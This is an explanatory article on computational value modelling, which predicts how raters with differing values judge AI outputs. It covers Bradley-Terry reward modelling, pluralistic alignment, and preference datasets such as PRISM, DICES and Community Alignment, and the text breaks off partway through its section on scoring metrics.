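# Computational value modelling: predicting how people with different values judge AI outputs

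## What is being predicted, and why an average is not enough

Computational value modelling means building statistical models that predict how a particular person or group would judge something an AI system has written. Such models are needed because of how developers make chatbots. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage. Being good at continuing text does not make a program useful or considerate, so developers add a later stage of training in which people compare candidate answers and the developers adjust the program towards the answers those people chose. This stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes it as arguably the most common approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line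 with human intentions and values.

The people who compare outputs often disagree, partly because they care about different things, so "in line with human values" is an incomplete description. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without also saying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. The mathematics of standard RLHF leaves no way to specify "for whom".

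### From judgements to a training signal

A rater is a person whose judgements of AI outputs researchers record. In the commonest set-up the rater reads a user's message and two candidate responses, A and B, and picks one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second program that gives each response a numerical score r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

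P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) notes that Elo ratings, which are used in chess, approximate the same model. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly, with no further input from the raters.

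Suppose someone tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss, and it can reply with secular comfort (response A) or with talk of God and prayer (response B). Six of ten raters always prefer A, and the other four always prefer B. The share choosing A is 0.6, so the formula gives a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

A different group of ten people could all lean slightly towards the secular reply, each picking it six times in ten. The share would again be 0.6 and the gap 0.41. Always sending the secular reply is a decent policy for this group because it leaves no one much worse off. In the divided group, the same policy is wrong about four people every time, and collecting more choices of the same sort will not reveal this.

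Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove the general version of this. They count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and describe a question by three quantities. The average direction of preference is μ. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance between people in their own average choice. Finally, α is the share of responses that would have been a tie or an abstention if the form had allowed one. Anonymous forced choices determine only μ, unless everyone agrees. In the example, μ is 0.2 for both groups, while τ is 0.96 for the divided group and 0 for the mild leaners. The same choices would fit equally well with a group in which two people want the secular reply and the other eight have no view and tick a box at random.

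Their proof also shows which extra data would help. In a large population divided six to four, two people drawn at random disagree 48% of the time. If the division is persistent, one person asked twice never gives contradictory answers, but if everyone chooses the majority option 60% of the time, one person asked twice also gives contradictory answers 48% of the time. The rate of disagreement between people minus the rate of self-contradiction always equals τ/2. Letting raters decline to choose makes it possible to recover α. These results assume an idealised rater whose second answer does not depend on remembering the first, and the only experiments use synthetic data that the researchers generated from their own constructions. A related result in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) is that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the whole distribution of preferences among differing raters,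 and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

Saravanan and colleagues treat each question separately. Much of value modelling instead relies on data that record how each rater answered many questions. If the four people who chose the religious reply here also choose religious replies elsewhere, it is very unlikely that all ten raters share the same mild leaning.

The Bradley-Terry formula does not specify where the randomness in choices comes from. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes an interpretation under which the formula holds: each response has a true utility, each randomly drawn rater adds a personal bias, and the biases follow a logistic distribution. Under this interpretation, the four religious raters are people whose bias happened to outweigh the secular reply's advantage in utility. *Distributional Preference Learning*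 (2023) uses a more neutral term, hidden context, for anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the preference model's training data.

Practice can be worse than the example, because developers often take a majority vote before fitting a model. A six-to-four split then enters the data as a plain win for the secular reply. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained Bradley-Terry reward models on two datasets in which several raters had judged each pair of responses. Where the raters agreed, the models fitted to majority labels gave their favoured response an average probability of 0.79 in one dataset and 0.75 in the other. Where most raters had called the pair a tie, the averages were still 0.66 and 0.67. Where raters took opposite sides, the gap between the two responses' scores was about as large as where they agreed, even when the models were trained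 on every individual answer. These models were small by current standards, but a larger public reward model did no better on ties (0.76, against 0.84 for agreed pairs).

### The task and its three targets

A value model estimates P(y | x, r), the probability that rater r gives judgement y on output x. (Earlier, r denoted a reward.) The judgement can be a choice between two responses, a score from 1 to 5, or a label such as "offensive". In practice, r stands for the information the model has about the rater, such as an identifier that links their past ratings, their age and religion, or a paragraph about what they value. Without any such information, the model can only estimate P(y | x), and its best prediction in the example is "60% secular" for all ten people.

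Researchers point such models at three targets. One is the single person: which reply will this rater choose? Another is a group, say Catholics over sixty, and the share of them who would choose the religious reply. The last is the spread over a whole population, meaning how judgements divide, with no claim about who stands on which side. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, write the group version as P(y | x, g). When the groups do not overlap and together cover everyone, the population's spread is the weighted sum

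P(y | x) = Σ w(g) · P(y | x, g)

where w(g) is the share of the population in group g.

Predictions for individuals can be added up to predict a population, but an accurate prediction for a population can be wrong about the groups and individuals in it. Wu and Bodhwani give the case of two groups of equal size that choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model that has the two reversed. The model correctly predicts an even split for the population but is off by 0.6 for each group. Similarly, a model that predicted that four of the ten raters wanted the religious reply, but picked four of the secular raters as the ones who did, would have the spread exactly right and be wrong about eight of the ten people. Even good predictions for individuals give a good prediction for a population only if those individuals resemble the population. It is therefore hard to assess a claim that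 a model "captures diverse values" without knowing which of the three targets it predicts.

P(y | x, r) does not include the date of the rating. Tomašev and colleagues stress that values shift with a person's experiences and with social conditions, so a fitted model describes raters as they were when they rated.

### Judgements, preferences and values

Only judgements, the boxes that raters ticked, are on record. A preference is how a rater ranks the two responses in their own mind. A value is something the rater cares about, such as honesty or piety, that can give them a reason for the preference. Raters can easily make the same judgement with different preferences or values behind it. One rater may choose the secular reply to the grieving user because she does not believe in God. Another, who does believe, may choose it because he thinks a machine should not preach to strangers. If the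 next user says that she is a practising Catholic and asks for a prayer, these two raters may well disagree, and we could not have predicted this from their first judgement.

Judgements also reflect many things that have little to do with values. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the response pairs that had divided raters in their two datasets and coded the likely causes, allowing several per pair. Differences in length appeared in 38% and 44% of the pairs, and differences in formatting in 20% and 32%. Disagreements over refusing on safety grounds, which look more like conflicts of value, appeared in 16% of pairs in one dataset and none in the other. Errors that some raters missed or took less seriously appeared in 14% and 24%. These judgements depend partly on raters' knowledge, because someone who cannot spot a false statement will not mark it down. The coding required judgement, and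 the three researchers who checked it agreed only moderately. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) adds lapses of attention and unclear instructions to the list of causes. A model trained on data like these will also learn how long people like answers to be, so "value model" is a somewhat loose name for it.

The research literature seldom draws these distinctions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review led from Google. The papers dated from 2016 to 2024, and each cited at least one of four well-known works on training with human feedback. The reviewers report that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Most (82%) used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% used principles as the basis. About 90% treated values as measurable, and 91%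 did not refer to any specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

Those figures need some discounting. All four starting papers are about preference-based training or the assistants it produces, which partly explains why the papers that cite them rely heavily on preferences. Smart and colleagues also put the overall agreement between coders at around 85%, but the fifteen questions in their own table average about 70%. On whether a paper defines value at all, coders agreed 75% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The sample also ends before much of the recent work on differing values was published. Most of the sampled papers probably do leave "values" undefined, but the exact share is uncertain.

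A philosophical objection underlies the review. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which assumes that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an AI system is aligned when it satisfies one person's preferences or the aggregate of many people's. They call "preference" a thin concept because it ranks one option above another without explaining why. Values such as helpfulness or beauty are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate a thing. On their account, people construct preferences from values and reasons by evaluating the options on several criteria, weighing those criteria against one another where possible, and then deciding.

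People's reasons for their rankings determine what they will say about an unfamiliar option, so a model that has learned only the rankings may fail on new material, as with the two secular choosers above. Sometimes those reasons don't settle which option is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a choice between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom, where a person may rank neither option first without thinking them equal. A single score per response cannot represent this, and a forced choice makes it look like a preference.

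The complaint also has a statistical side. Alignment researchers often model human choice with a rule in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β · utility), where β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and the gap in scores equals β times the gap in utility. A score gap of 0.41 can therefore come from a careless rater with a strong preference or a careful rater with a weak one.

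How much this objection counts against value modelling depends on what the modelling is used for. The objection has least force against predicting ratings, because researchers can check a prediction against the rater's actual answer, whatever the rater's reasons, but cannot check a claim about someone's deepest values that way. It has more force when the new outputs differ a lot from the old ones, and most when a correct prediction is treated as an instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that AI systems should follow norms that suit their social role and that stakeholders have negotiated and agreed on. If they are right, even a perfect estimate of P(y | x, r) for every person alive would not settle what the chatbot ought to write to the grieving user.

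### How disagreement stopped being noise

Researchers in language processing long treated disagreement between raters as a fault. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, trace this habit to early tasks such as tagging parts of speech, where experts supplied a single "gold" label and any other answer counted as a mistake. The habit persisted as researchers turned, from the 1990s, to hate speech and other matters of everyday language, and replaced the experts with large numbers of paid online workers, who disagreed more. A growing number of researchers came to see some of that disagreement as legitimate, and in 2022 Plank proposed the term "human label variation" to distinguish it from errors such as misread instructions or misclicks. Xu and colleagues go further and argue, as an explicitly moral position, that this variation should be preserved as an end in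 itself (the *Selbstzweck* of their title), whether or not it improves a system's performance.

Preference data only partly reflects this change of view. Zhang and colleagues found opposing preferences in over 30% of pairs across their two datasets, and attributed most of them to the raters' own leanings and a minority to error. Yet Xu and colleagues point out that major public preference datasets give each item either one rater's label or a single consensus label. It would also be a mistake to assume that all disagreement is meaningful. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not class observed variation as signal or noise in advance. That caution seems right given what Saravanan and colleagues proved about anonymous choices, because richer data is needed to tell signal from noise.

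### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people whose values differ, instead of one averaged person. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three ways a system could be pluralistic, and its terms became the field's standard vocabulary.

An Overton pluralistic system gives all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Such a system would offer the grieving user secular comfort and also mention prayer or a religious community. "Reasonable" is difficult to define. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it, and they concede that a poorly chosen window produces false balance.

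A steerably pluralistic system answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. If it is told that the user is Catholic, it writes a response that a Catholic would find fitting. Someone has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label like "Catholic" invites stereotypes, since plenty of Catholics would have picked response A.

A distributionally pluralistic system gives each answer as often as a reference population would. Over many runs, it would write the religious reply four times in ten. This suits simulated surveys better than a chatbot, where the grieving user would get a reply picked at random. The system also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. And it needs a population to match, but it is not obvious which population that should be for a product with users everywhere.

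Sorensen and colleagues suspected that ordinary alignment training makes a model's answers match the distribution of answers in a population less closely. They compared several language models from 2023 and 2024, before and after that training, with survey answers from real populations, using a distance on which 0 means identical distributions. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and respondents in the United States, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after training. It also rose for nearly every other model; the exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire. They offer these results as initial evidence.

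Value models serve the three forms of pluralism unequally. Distributional pluralism requires predictions of how judgements are spread over a population. Steerable pluralism requires P(y | x, r) or P(y | x, g), to check whether the people a response is meant for would accept it. Researchers disagree about whether tailoring a chatbot to one user counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) files personalisation under steerable pluralism, while Wu and Bodhwani keep it separate, because satisfying one user doesn't show how a system represents disagreement among many. Of the 70 works in their survey, 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a real human population to measure it against. Counting a paper once for each combination it tested, they record 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton. None of the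 Overton entries covered a particular country or subgroup.

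## The data: who judged which responses

Much of the preference data that developers have published cannot be used to build a value model, because it does not record who made each judgement. A well-known example is HH, released by the AI company Anthropic in 2022, which holds 169,352 comparisons but does not show which ones came from the same person. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the comparisons came from 115 raters, and that 28 of them made most of the choices. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, such very small pools are common, and the raters sometimes work for the developer.

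The data must at least identify each rater by a code that stays the same across everything that person judges. Each rater also needs to have made many judgements, since two or three choices fit almost any account of what someone values. Several people should judge the same item, because otherwise a difference between two raters may come from their having seen different texts. To predict the judgements of people who have rated nothing, a model needs other information about them, such as their age, their religion or a statement of what they care about. The responses being compared must also express different values, since a choice between two secular replies reveals nothing about a rater's faith.

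How much each of these requirements matters depends on what the model predicts. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* that models of how a population divides, and methods that group raters by how similarly they judge, need many raters on the same items. A model of individuals can work without any overlap if it uses the text of the items. One rater's verdict on a reply about prayer then helps to predict another's verdict on a reply about church weddings, although neither saw the other's item.

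### What a fixed budget can buy

Suppose a project can pay for N judgements, each rater judges m items, and k raters judge each item. The project then has N/m raters and N/k items. Nobody judges the same item twice, so m cannot be larger than the number of items, which means that

m × k ≤ N

A project reaches this limit when every participant judges every item. From there, the only way to get more ratings per person is to have fewer people judge each item. A project that stays well below the limit covers more people and more items, but provides less information about each.

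*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes DICES, a two-part collection of safety judgements. In one part, all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, which makes 43,050 judgements. With about the same number of judgements, 1,000 people could all have judged the same 43 conversations, which would have measured differences between groups more precisely but on very few topics. Alternatively, about 2,150 people could each have judged 20 conversations that nobody else judged. Both money and raters' patience limit how many conversations each person can judge. The median time per conversation was two minutes, so the full set would take a typical rater nearly twelve hours.

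Low overlap makes estimates of how raters split very imprecise. If six of ten raters choose the secular reply, the 95% margin of error on that 60% is about 30 percentage points. With 104 raters it is 9 points, and for a subgroup of 23 within those 104 it is 20. Wu and Bodhwani similarly warn that, in survey data, an estimate for people with a particular combination of age, gender and religion may be based on far fewer respondents than an estimate for any one of those attributes.

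### DICES and PRISM

Aroyo and colleagues chose their conversations from about 8,000 in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Raters read a conversation of up to five turns and checked the chatbot's last response against a list of possible faults, including harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, that rater's overall verdict was "unsafe". The raters of the 350 conversations (DICES-350) all lived in the United States, and the researchers aimed for equal numbers in twelve groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic categories. In the other part (DICES-990), 173 raters in the United States and India each judged some of the 990 conversations. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, whereas Aroyo and colleagues say most projects use three to five.

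A trust-and-safety specialist also labelled each of the 350 conversations in DICES-350. The majority of raters disagreed with the specialist on 34% of the conversations. Most of these disagreements, 30% of all conversations, were ones the specialist labelled "unsafe" and the majority labelled "safe".

DICES is limited for value modelling because raters judged one response at a time, so the data do not show which reply they would have wanted instead. Its two parts together also contain only 1,340 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters in DICES-350 for low-quality work. Warning signs included working suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label, though a rater who sincerely found nothing unsafe could also give every conversation the same label. The researchers accept that distinguishing sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

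For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) prioritised collecting ratings from a wide range of people over having many people rate the same responses. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, which supplies paid participants for online studies. After a survey about their background and values, 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Each person wrote an opening message, saw up to four replies from different models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not display the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which offered two replies per turn.

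To elicit disagreement, Kirk and colleagues asked each person for two conversations on any subject, two on something important to their values, and two on something controversial in their community. They also told the models to keep replies within 50 words, so that length would not drive the ratings. This removes one of the most common causes of disagreement unrelated to values (see the previous section).

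Scores contain more information than choices. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that they show how much a person prefers one reply to another and allow comparisons between all the replies. Scoring four replies gives six comparisons, whereas choosing the best of four gives only three comparisons and doesn't rank the other replies against each other. But two people who like a reply equally may score it 70 and 90, and Kirk and colleagues concede that scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

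Because people wrote their own messages, almost every PRISM conversation has only one rater. Kirk and colleagues found that people's choice of topic varied somewhat with their identity, so two raters who seem to have different tastes may simply have discussed different subjects. There is also little data per person, about six conversations and 19 rated turns. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues trained and tested value models on about 8,000 choices from PRISM. They found the results noisier than on their four larger datasets and believe the main reason was too little data.

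### When the candidate responses share one outlook

PRISM's raters could only choose among replies that the models wrote. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, a team led from Meta, suspected that this range was too narrow. Their example is the grieving user in the previous section. If models almost always offer secular comfort, people who would prefer a religious reply can rarely show that preference.

To test this, the researchers measured values on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. Inglehart and Welzel used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying scales behind many correlated answers. The first dimension runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, which stress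 reason and individual choice and are more open to social change. The second runs from survival values to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first and are associated with low trust and low tolerance of outsiders. Self-expression values favour tolerance, gender equality, environmental protection and a say in public decisions.

The researchers picked 60 everyday requests, such as productivity tips or a wedding toast. For each one, they had Llama 3.3, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, write replies that differed along one value dimension. They chose three of these by hand, one for each end of the dimension and one balanced, and added the model's default reply as a fourth option. About 70% of the requests used the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, which had divided people most in a pilot study with around 200 people per country; the rest used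 gender roles or individualism. The polling company YouGov then recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the requests, translated where necessary, and picked the best of the four replies.

A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. A person's position on each dimension was the average of their scores. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same requests freely, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which side of the balanced reply each answer fell on.

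People's scores centred on the balanced point, with many people in every quadrant of the plot. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the quadrant that combines secular-rational with self-expression values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. The models' answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, though less strongly, and in Hindi some models' answers moved towards the traditional and survival ends.

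The 41% figure is less certain than the direction of the lean. It excludes every case in which a person picked the default Llama reply, which accounted for 61% of choices in the United States and between 35% (India) and 53% (Italy) in the other countries. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it would have given those values two of the four options. But the exclusion hides how often people were content with an ordinary model's reply. When the default choices were included, scores shifted towards self-expression but remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational.

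The individual scores also rest on very few choices. About 14 of the 20 requests concerned the two dimensions, or seven each if they were evenly divided. After the default choices are removed, an average American has about three left per dimension. If people with no leanings chose at random among the three remaining replies, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the variation among people is therefore probably chance. The models' scores vary much less by chance because they are averaged over all the relevant requests. But this kind of chance can't explain why the models' average is so far from the centre of the human scores.

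The judge is another source of error. Its labels matched the researchers' 80–84% of the time on traditional versus secular-rational values and 88–91% on the other dimension, depending on the language. Those tests used replies the researchers had chosen to be clearly distinct, which are easier to label than ordinary model answers. The models are also old by now. The Claude models, for example, date from October 2024 to February 2025.

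### Why training could not recover the missing preferences

Developers usually collect candidate responses by sampling a model several times independently. Zhang, Milli and colleagues generated sets of four candidates in this way for their everyday requests. Averaged over models, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model pick less likely words more often, did not reliably help, since different wording can express the same values.

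To fix this, they asked one model to write all four responses at once and told it that the responses should "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither dimension. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes a second of the same kind less likely.

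The Bradley-Terry formula makes it clear why this matters for learning. Suppose a rater's score for a response is r = w · v + u, where v is how religious the response is, w is how much the rater wants that, and u covers everything else. The gap between A and B is then

r(A) − r(B) = w · (v(A) − v(B)) + u(A) − u(B)

If the two responses are equally religious in every pair, w drops out of the formula. A devout rater and an atheist would then produce the same data, and collecting more of it would not help estimate w.

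Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using PRISM's opening messages (5,463 for training and 608 for testing) and three sources of candidates. One was ordinary sampling from Llama 3.3, another was PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and the third was Llama 3.3 with the request for diverse values. GPT-4o played a rater who always prefers one of the four values, and the researchers tried to make two Llama models follow that preference with four methods:

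- Prompting shows the model ten messages with the preferred replies. If those replies are ordinary ones, there is little in them to imitate.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the preferred replies. When all four candidates are secular, the least secular of them is still a secular reply.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected ones. It learns from the differences between them, which here have little to do with the value in question.
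- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes new replies, and the judge compares them with a candidate from the dataset. The judge can reward a traditional reply only if the model writes one, which it seldom does.

The outcome measure was how often the judge preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's, so 0.50 means no change. These are the results for DPO on the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters:

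| Value to be learned | Ordinary sampling, one model | PRISM's replies from 21 models | One model asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Traditional | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Self-expression | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Survival | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Responses from one model asked for variety made better training data than responses from 21 models sampled in the ordinary way. The researchers conclude that standard methods fail to learn these preferences from ordinary candidates. That is slightly too strong, because fine-tuning on PRISM's replies still gave rates of 0.60 to 0.65 for survival values. The diverse candidates also did not help in every case. When the smaller model learned survival values from prompting, it scored 0.43 with the diverse candidates and 0.49 with PRISM's. The GRPO results are harder to interpret, because with ordinary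 candidates the researchers often had to hold the model closer to its starting point to stop it collapsing into refusals. But supervised fine-tuning and DPO show the same pattern without that complication.

These training experiments used no human raters. The same GPT-4o judge supplied the preferences and scored the results, and it matched the researchers' labels on 85.8% of 120 test comparisons for the first dimension and 78.3% for the second. Using one judge is reasonable for testing whether a preference can be learned, because a method should be able to learn the judge's preferences even if its judgments are wrong. It does not test whether people with traditional values would like the trained model's replies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call the positive result weaker than the negative one because they tested it on only two dimensions.

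### Community Alignment

The team then collected a dataset of real choices, called Community Alignment, with candidates generated in the new way. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. These raters are separate from the 15,000 people in the YouGov survey. They came through a data-labelling company, which paid them $28 to $90 an hour, and were instructed to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might want. Each conversation had two to four turns, and at every turn the rater picked the best of four replies. On the first turn, one of the four was Llama's default.

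The median rater completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, more than three times as many comparisons as in PRISM. Raters wrote some of the opening messages, and others came from a prepared list. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prepared prompts. The two datasets in *Diverging Preferences* also had several raters per pair, so Zhang, Milli and colleagues overstate somewhat when they describe this overlap as a first for a preference dataset. But those two datasets did not combine the overlap with this much data per person and this range of languages.

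| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Aroyo and colleagues | Aroyo and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues | Zhang, Milli and colleagues |
| What raters judged | Safety of a chatbot's last response | Safety of a chatbot's last response | Two to four replies, each scored 1–100 | Best of four replies |
| Raters | 123 (104 after exclusions) | 173 (160 after exclusions) | 1,396 with conversations | 3,603 |
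| Where they lived | United States | United States, India | 38 countries | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Judgements per person | 350 conversations | About 417 conversations | About 19 turns | Median of 67 choices |
| Raters per item | All of them | 60–70 | One | At least ten on 2,582 prompts |
| Known about raters | Age, gender, ethnicity | Country, age, gender, ethnicity, education | Detailed demographics, stated preferences, own account of values | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics |

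(The education field for DICES-990 comes from *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data.)

A language model wrote the prepared prompts under instructions to avoid politics, mental and emotional health, physical health, misinformation and human rights, among other subjects. Raters could bring up politics or religion in their own messages, but usually nobody else judged the same item. The part of the dataset best suited to comparing people therefore avoids many of the subjects on which their values conflict most. Llama wrote all the candidate responses, so a "traditional" reply in these data is Llama's version of one.

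### Newer releases and opinion surveys

Several other datasets appeared in 2026. The largest by number of people is HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected for Prolific and describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Each of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to two anonymous models at once, on a topic of their choice, and said which was better on five measures. They made 119,890 judgements in total, or about one pair of models per person, which is enough to compare age groups but far too little to learn an individual's values. HUMAINE allowed ties, which the previous section showed to be informative. People declared a tie 10% of the time on the overall winner, but 65% on "trust, ethics and safety". Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely bring out differences on that measure, which supports PRISM's practice of asking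 people to raise values and controversies.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset with a more even balance. For each scenario, ten people said which of two actions was preferable, or that they were neutral. The 550 raters made about 23,000 judgements, an average of around 42 each. They judged courses of action in described situations, which is somewhat different from judging a chatbot's wording.

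Opinion surveys are even further from judgments of AI outputs. OpinionQA, which researchers in this field often use, consists of questions from American opinion polls. The part that Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues used has some 10,000 people answering 77 questions, for 731,000 answers in total. Very few datasets of AI outputs come close to having as many people, as many answers per person and as much overlap in what people answered. But these answers are views on public questions, and knowing that someone favours stricter immigration rules doesn't show how they think a chatbot should answer a question about them.

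The YouGov survey offers some evidence of how far people's judgements of AI outputs diverge from their views. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions account for large differences between countries in answers to the World Values Survey. But when people in the YouGov survey chose among chatbot replies to everyday requests, their choices were similar across the five countries, and most of the variation was within countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues think this may be because the requests were not political.

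*PLURAL* (2026) is a dataset of about 500,000 preference examples for 20 countries. A language model pipeline turned answers from the Integrated Values Survey, which spans 92 countries, into invented scenarios with preferred responses. The method produces data cheaply for countries that other datasets miss, but nobody chose the preferred responses. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan still found that models trained on the data represented their national values better. But the YouGov results are a reason not to assume that a model that represents a nation's values better will also give a particular person the reply they would choose.

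### Who is missing

All the raters in these datasets were recruited online and agreed to do the work for pay. Kirk and colleagues could get census-matched samples only for Britain and the United States, where Prolific has enough members. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies to stop a few countries from dominating. All their participants spoke English, and the sample still leans white, Western and educated.

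Community Alignment has far more material in other languages, but not many more people who speak no English. The task instructions were in English, participants wrote their explanations in English so that the staff checking quality could read them, and the labelling company screened for some English proficiency. People in Brazil or India who speak no English are therefore absent, even though the conversations were in Portuguese or Hindi. People who do not use generative AI are also excluded, because the recruitment targets described its users.

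Some eligible groups took part less than others. Many raters over 55 needed help by video call to use the software, and this age group makes up only 4% of the Indian sample and 12% of the American one. Men make up 69% of the Indian sample. In the United States, 77% of raters had completed at least a degree or other post-secondary qualification, and 33% placed themselves on the political left, compared with 17% on the right.

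Zhang, Milli and colleagues supply a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education or politics. Of the Americans in it, 34% are on the left and 15% on the right. Petrova and colleagues instead weight their results to match census figures. Weighting gives more influence to the older people who took part, and it works only if they resemble those who did not. It cannot easily fix a shortage of pensioners who struggle with web forms, because the few who joined probably struggle less than the rest.

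How much these gaps matter depends on what the value model has to predict. An estimate for a whole population needs a prediction for every group in it, so the weighted sum in the previous section will include a guess for any group that nobody sampled. A model of one person doesn't need a representative sample as long as that person has supplied ratings. The gaps do the most harm when the model has to predict the judgments of a new person whose group the data barely cover.

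### What written reasons add

Written explanations can help distinguish raters who made the same choice for different reasons, like the two secular choosers in the previous section. In Community Alignment, raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. One preferred a reply for "its measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace", which suggests what that person might want from an answer about schooling. PRISM also has comments, averaging 29 words, but they cover the whole conversation and are harder to connect to a particular choice.

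These explanations are only indirect evidence of people's values. In Community Alignment, auditors also graded a sample of them as a quality check, and the company removed raters whose explanations were repeatedly poor or looked machine-written. This gave raters a reason to write something that sounded thoughtful, whether or not it was why they chose a response. Many also wrote in a second language.

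PRISM also asked people to briefly describe their guiding principles and to rate how important various qualities in an AI system were to them. They largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. Their ratings varied widely on whether an AI system should reflect their values, with an average of 54. After each conversation, people rated how much the same qualities had mattered in their choice of model. Kirk and colleagues found that these ratings correlated only weakly with the importance people had stated before the conversations. The design of the task may partly explain the weak correlations, but they are still a reason to test descriptions of a person's values against that person's later choices.

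## How predictions are scored, and how accurate they could be

To test a value model, researchers withhold some recorded judgements from its training data and compare them with the model's predictions. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of judgements the model predicts correctly. Of the ten raters who judged the replies to the grieving user, six preferred the secular one. A model with no information about the raters does best by predicting the secular reply every time, which gives an accuracy of 60%.

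On a rating scale, accuracy counts all wrong predictions equally, however far off they are, so researchers often use mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual scores. The best prediction can depend on which measure is used. Suppose a rater has a 40% chance of scoring a reply 1 and a 30% chance each of scoring it 4 or 5. The most likely score, 1, is the best prediction for accuracy, but the median, 4, has the lowest expected absolute error, at 1.5 points compared with 2.1 for a prediction of 1.

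### Log loss, calibration and usable information

Neither measure uses the probability that the model gave to its answer. Log loss does. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judgement the rater actually made. For a model that gives the secular reply a probability of 0.6 for all ten raters, the log loss is

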